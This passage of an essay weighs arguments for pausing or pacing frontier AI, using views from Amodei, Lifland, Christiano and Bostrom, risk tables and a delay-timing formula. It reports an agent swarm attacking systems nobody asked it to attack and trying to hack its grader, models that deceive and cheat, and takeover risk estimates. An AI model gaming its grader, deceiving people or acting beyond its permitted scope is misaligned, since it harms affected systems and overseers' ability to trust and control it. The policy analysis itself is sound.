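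Slow adoption could make the transition more dangerous if capabilities keep rising, because people learn what AI can do, and how it fails, mostly by using it. Voters and regulators would then have less understanding to act on. Patel headlines the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil with a similar concern about pausing: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

Slow adoption might also make AI safer. A system that controls few factories, power grids or weapons has fewer ways to do harm, so people might have a better chance of shutting it down. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, seems to doubt that this would be enough. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

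### One or two years, or many?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, bases the case for pacing on two events of 2026. The first is AI's acceleration of AI research. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

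Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent them on alignment.

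The AI Futures Project agrees with a slowdown but thinks one or two years is far too short. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. The table shows how a 10% transition risk would fall at different rates of safety progress.

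| Risk falls each year by | After 2 years | After 10 years | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of itself | 8.1% | 3.5% | 22 years |
| 29% of itself | 5.0% | 0.3% | 7 years |
| 50% of itself | 2.5% | 0.01% | 3 years |

Two years of delay could help a lot, as Amodei claims, and still not be enough, as Lifland argues. If Amodei's "greatly reduce" means at least halving the risk in two years, the risk has to fall by about 29% a year. At that rate, getting from 10% to 1% would take nearly seven years. The two do disagree about what to aim for. Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes him to imply that a slowdown in the United States alone might achieve this, although Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

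Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down.

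*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scenario in which a deal postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If safety progress cut the risk by only a tenth each year, a 10% risk would fall to 3.5% over those ten years. That would be a large improvement, but it would still leave far less confidence than the plan's supporters want, so the plan also depends on safety research going faster than in this example or on the deal lasting beyond 2040.

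Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His three reasons mostly explain why a pause would be undesirable. Whether one is feasible depends mainly on whether China would join and whether inspectors could check that it had paused.

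In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection, since he wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company and a government able to block both releases and training. But they do so only if the law is strict enough to bind Anthropic too, even when a delay would make it lose its lead.

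### Stopping now to be able to stop later

Christiano called for a pause in November 2026 because he thinks AI companies will probably need to slow down at some point during an intelligence explosion, and that weak security would prevent them from doing so. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety testing, someone could steal the model, or the methods behind it, and carry on without the testing. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

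Christiano has some evidence that AI companies can't keep intruders out of their systems. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached internal messages or shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. A foreign intelligence service would presumably do better. Christiano thinks fixing the problem would take months, possibly 6 to 12.

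He puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks superintelligence built at full speed would lead to a takeover at least 30% of the time. If the transition risk is 30%, a year of delay that cut it by a tenth would lower it by three percentage points, compared with one point if the risk is 10%.

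In the longer quotations in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano raises concerns beyond security. He says that risk assessment and governance are probably also too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong. On alignment, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. For that to work, people need time to check what those systems propose, and they will have it only if they can slow down.

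This is probably the easiest kind of pause to defend. It has a definite purpose, it ends when companies meet a condition that outsiders can test, and it is useful even to someone who thinks alignment will be easy, because stolen algorithms would still help a careless developer. Its main weakness is political. Christiano, who spoke as a private citizen, admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but that agreement would be hard to reach at two companies with investors.

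### Does safety research need the newest models?

Some people think an early pause would waste time, because researchers can't fix problems in systems that don't exist yet. Bostrom builds this idea into his model of safety progress. In the model, progress is moderate before AGI exists. It then becomes very fast for weeks to months, a "safety windfall", because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress remains fast for around a year, until the easy problems run out.

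If Bostrom is right, the timing of a delay matters more than its length. Suppose the transition risk is 20%, and a year of research cuts it by a tenth before AGI exists but by half just afterwards. A one-year delay would then lower the risk to 18% if it came before AGI and to 10% if it came just after. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should get to AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

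In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander argues for something similar as a fallback. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to stop together at the last possible moment and "burn the lead", spending however many months they are ahead on alignment research with nearly superintelligent AI. SURA is his name for the view that these companies should stop alone now and raise awareness. Companies that did so would have no lead left to spend on that research.

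Amodei's answer to the 2023 version of this objection also applies to the 2026 version. Researchers now have models that deceive, cheat and attack other computers, and they could keep studying them during a pause in building better ones. Nobody knows how much of what they learned would apply to superintelligence. But a developer that can't explain why its current agents attack systems they weren't told to attack can still do useful research without a more capable model.

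Late pauses are also hard to sustain. The leading companies are so close together that a lead might not last through even the initial burst of safety progress, and the theft of a model could end the pause in a day. Anyone who wants to rely on a late pause therefore has good reason to support Christiano's early one, or at least the security work it is meant to allow.

Waiting periods avoid part of the dilemma because researchers get both a new model and some time to study it before it speeds up work on the next one. But the length of the wait is fixed in advance, and researchers might need two weeks for one model and two years for another. Amodei wants an agency to have the power to extend the wait substantially, which would help if the agency were willing to do so against a company's wishes.

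### China and less careful developers

A long-standing objection to slowing down is that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, argued that a pause would favour the least responsible developers. *We're Not Ready*, from the same year, was more sympathetic to a pause but warned that campaigners might get only a "partial pause". Some countries might ban large training runs while researchers moved to others. Or a ban might cover only training, leaving companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips, which could let them recover much of the lost progress afterwards.

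These are good objections to a badly designed pause, and to American companies pausing alone. Newman estimates that the United States leads China by eight months. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept going at the same speed, China would end up four months ahead. The real gap would probably be smaller, since Chinese developers learn from American methods and would have fewer new ones to learn from. Christiano similarly says that new algorithms spread loosely even without theft.

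Losing the American lead would matter enormously if the danger is an authoritarian government with overwhelming power. If the danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it first, except that one country's developers may be more careful. Amodei worries about both dangers, so he wants to slow down only as far as the lead allows. Lifland's fallback plan is much the same, although he would first try hard to get a deal.

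Amodei wants Washington to pursue cooperation with China on AI safety while refusing to sell it powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to spend on safety, but they also make China less willing to cooperate. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the first essay within days. Kokotajlo and Erdil both told Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

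In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's AI development, but it might build some of the trust that a limit would require. Bostrom describes a modest next step for when both countries are about to build dangerous systems. Each country would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and its inspectors would check that the other's biggest data centres were idle.

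*AI Futures Project's AI 2040* goes much further. Under its plan, all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more competitors raise the danger because each invests more in speed. The plan therefore depends on the agreement limiting speed for everyone. If the agreement collapsed, many more companies would be able to race than can now.

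Even a pause with every country on board could go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, several of which depend on who imposes the pause:

- A leading company that spends its own lead does the least damage, since its pause ends when a rival catches up.
- A government ban with an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, with less public oversight.
- A global ban could become permanent, and the system that enforces it could become oppressive.

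Supporters of a pause can reduce some of these dangers by writing down in advance what would end it. Christiano's condition is a good example because companies either can or can't keep intruders away from their algorithms. "Until we know how to build it safely" is much harder to test, so a pause that depends on it is more likely to drag on, or to end because people lose patience.

### The people who die waiting

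About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Amodei has a personal reason to feel the harm of delay, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the threshold would be 33%.

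Few people propose never building it, so his timing model is more relevant. It assumes that people die at a rate $m_0$ before superintelligence and $m_1$ after it, and that the transition risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at rate $r$. The delay that maximises the expected remaining years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates, it gives these delays:

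| Transition risk today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Delaying advanced AI for many years makes sense only when the risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Waiting is often pointless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

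The "None" for a 10% risk that falls by a tenth a year depends on a simplified death rate, so it doesn't necessarily rule out the one-year delay in the example at the start of this section. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is much lower because most people alive are young or middle-aged. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With 0.75% in the formula, the best delay is nearly five years, or a little less if one allows for the population getting older.

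A simple count of lives also favors delay. One percentage point of transition risk equals about 83 million expected deaths, compared with the 62 million people who die in a year. Superintelligence couldn't save all 62 million immediately, since doctors would still have to test new treatments and get them to patients. But if safety work cut the risk by only a twentieth a year, the delay would save about 41 million expected lives, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

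All of this counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to benefit from such haste, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that he studied this view as one part of a more complicated ethics. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile.

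The same reasoning supports reducing some ordinary deployment friction. If a hospital takes five extra years to adopt a safe and useful diagnostic tool, some patients die who would otherwise have lived, and the delay does not make superintelligence safer. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI development for safety's sake can therefore consistently want to speed up the use of existing AI.

### Evidence of time well used

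Security is the easiest improvement to check. A company could hire professional attackers and report how far they got. If the attackers could still reach its algorithms after a year of slower development, the slowdown would have failed Christiano's test, however much the company had spent.

Good evidence that a delay was improving alignment would be researchers correctly predicting how a new model will misbehave before they test it, and then finding that their fixes work on problems they hadn't trained the model to avoid. A growing number of safety papers or a larger safety budget would be much weaker evidence, although a larger budget would at least show that a company wasn't using the time only to prepare a faster restart.

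Institutions would show that they work by stopping something, for example if embedded evaluators found a serious problem and the company or a regulator then held back a model that customers were waiting for. The equivalent for an international agreement would be inspectors visiting data centres in both countries, and the two governments settling at least one dispute without ending the deal.

Counting incidents such as the one at OpenAI and Hugging Face would also help show whether delay reduces risk, but the count would have to fall enough to offset any growth in the damage per incident. Amodei fears that the same degree of misalignment does far more damage in a more capable system. If serious incidents became a third less common over a year while the damage each could do doubled, the expected damage would still rise by a third.
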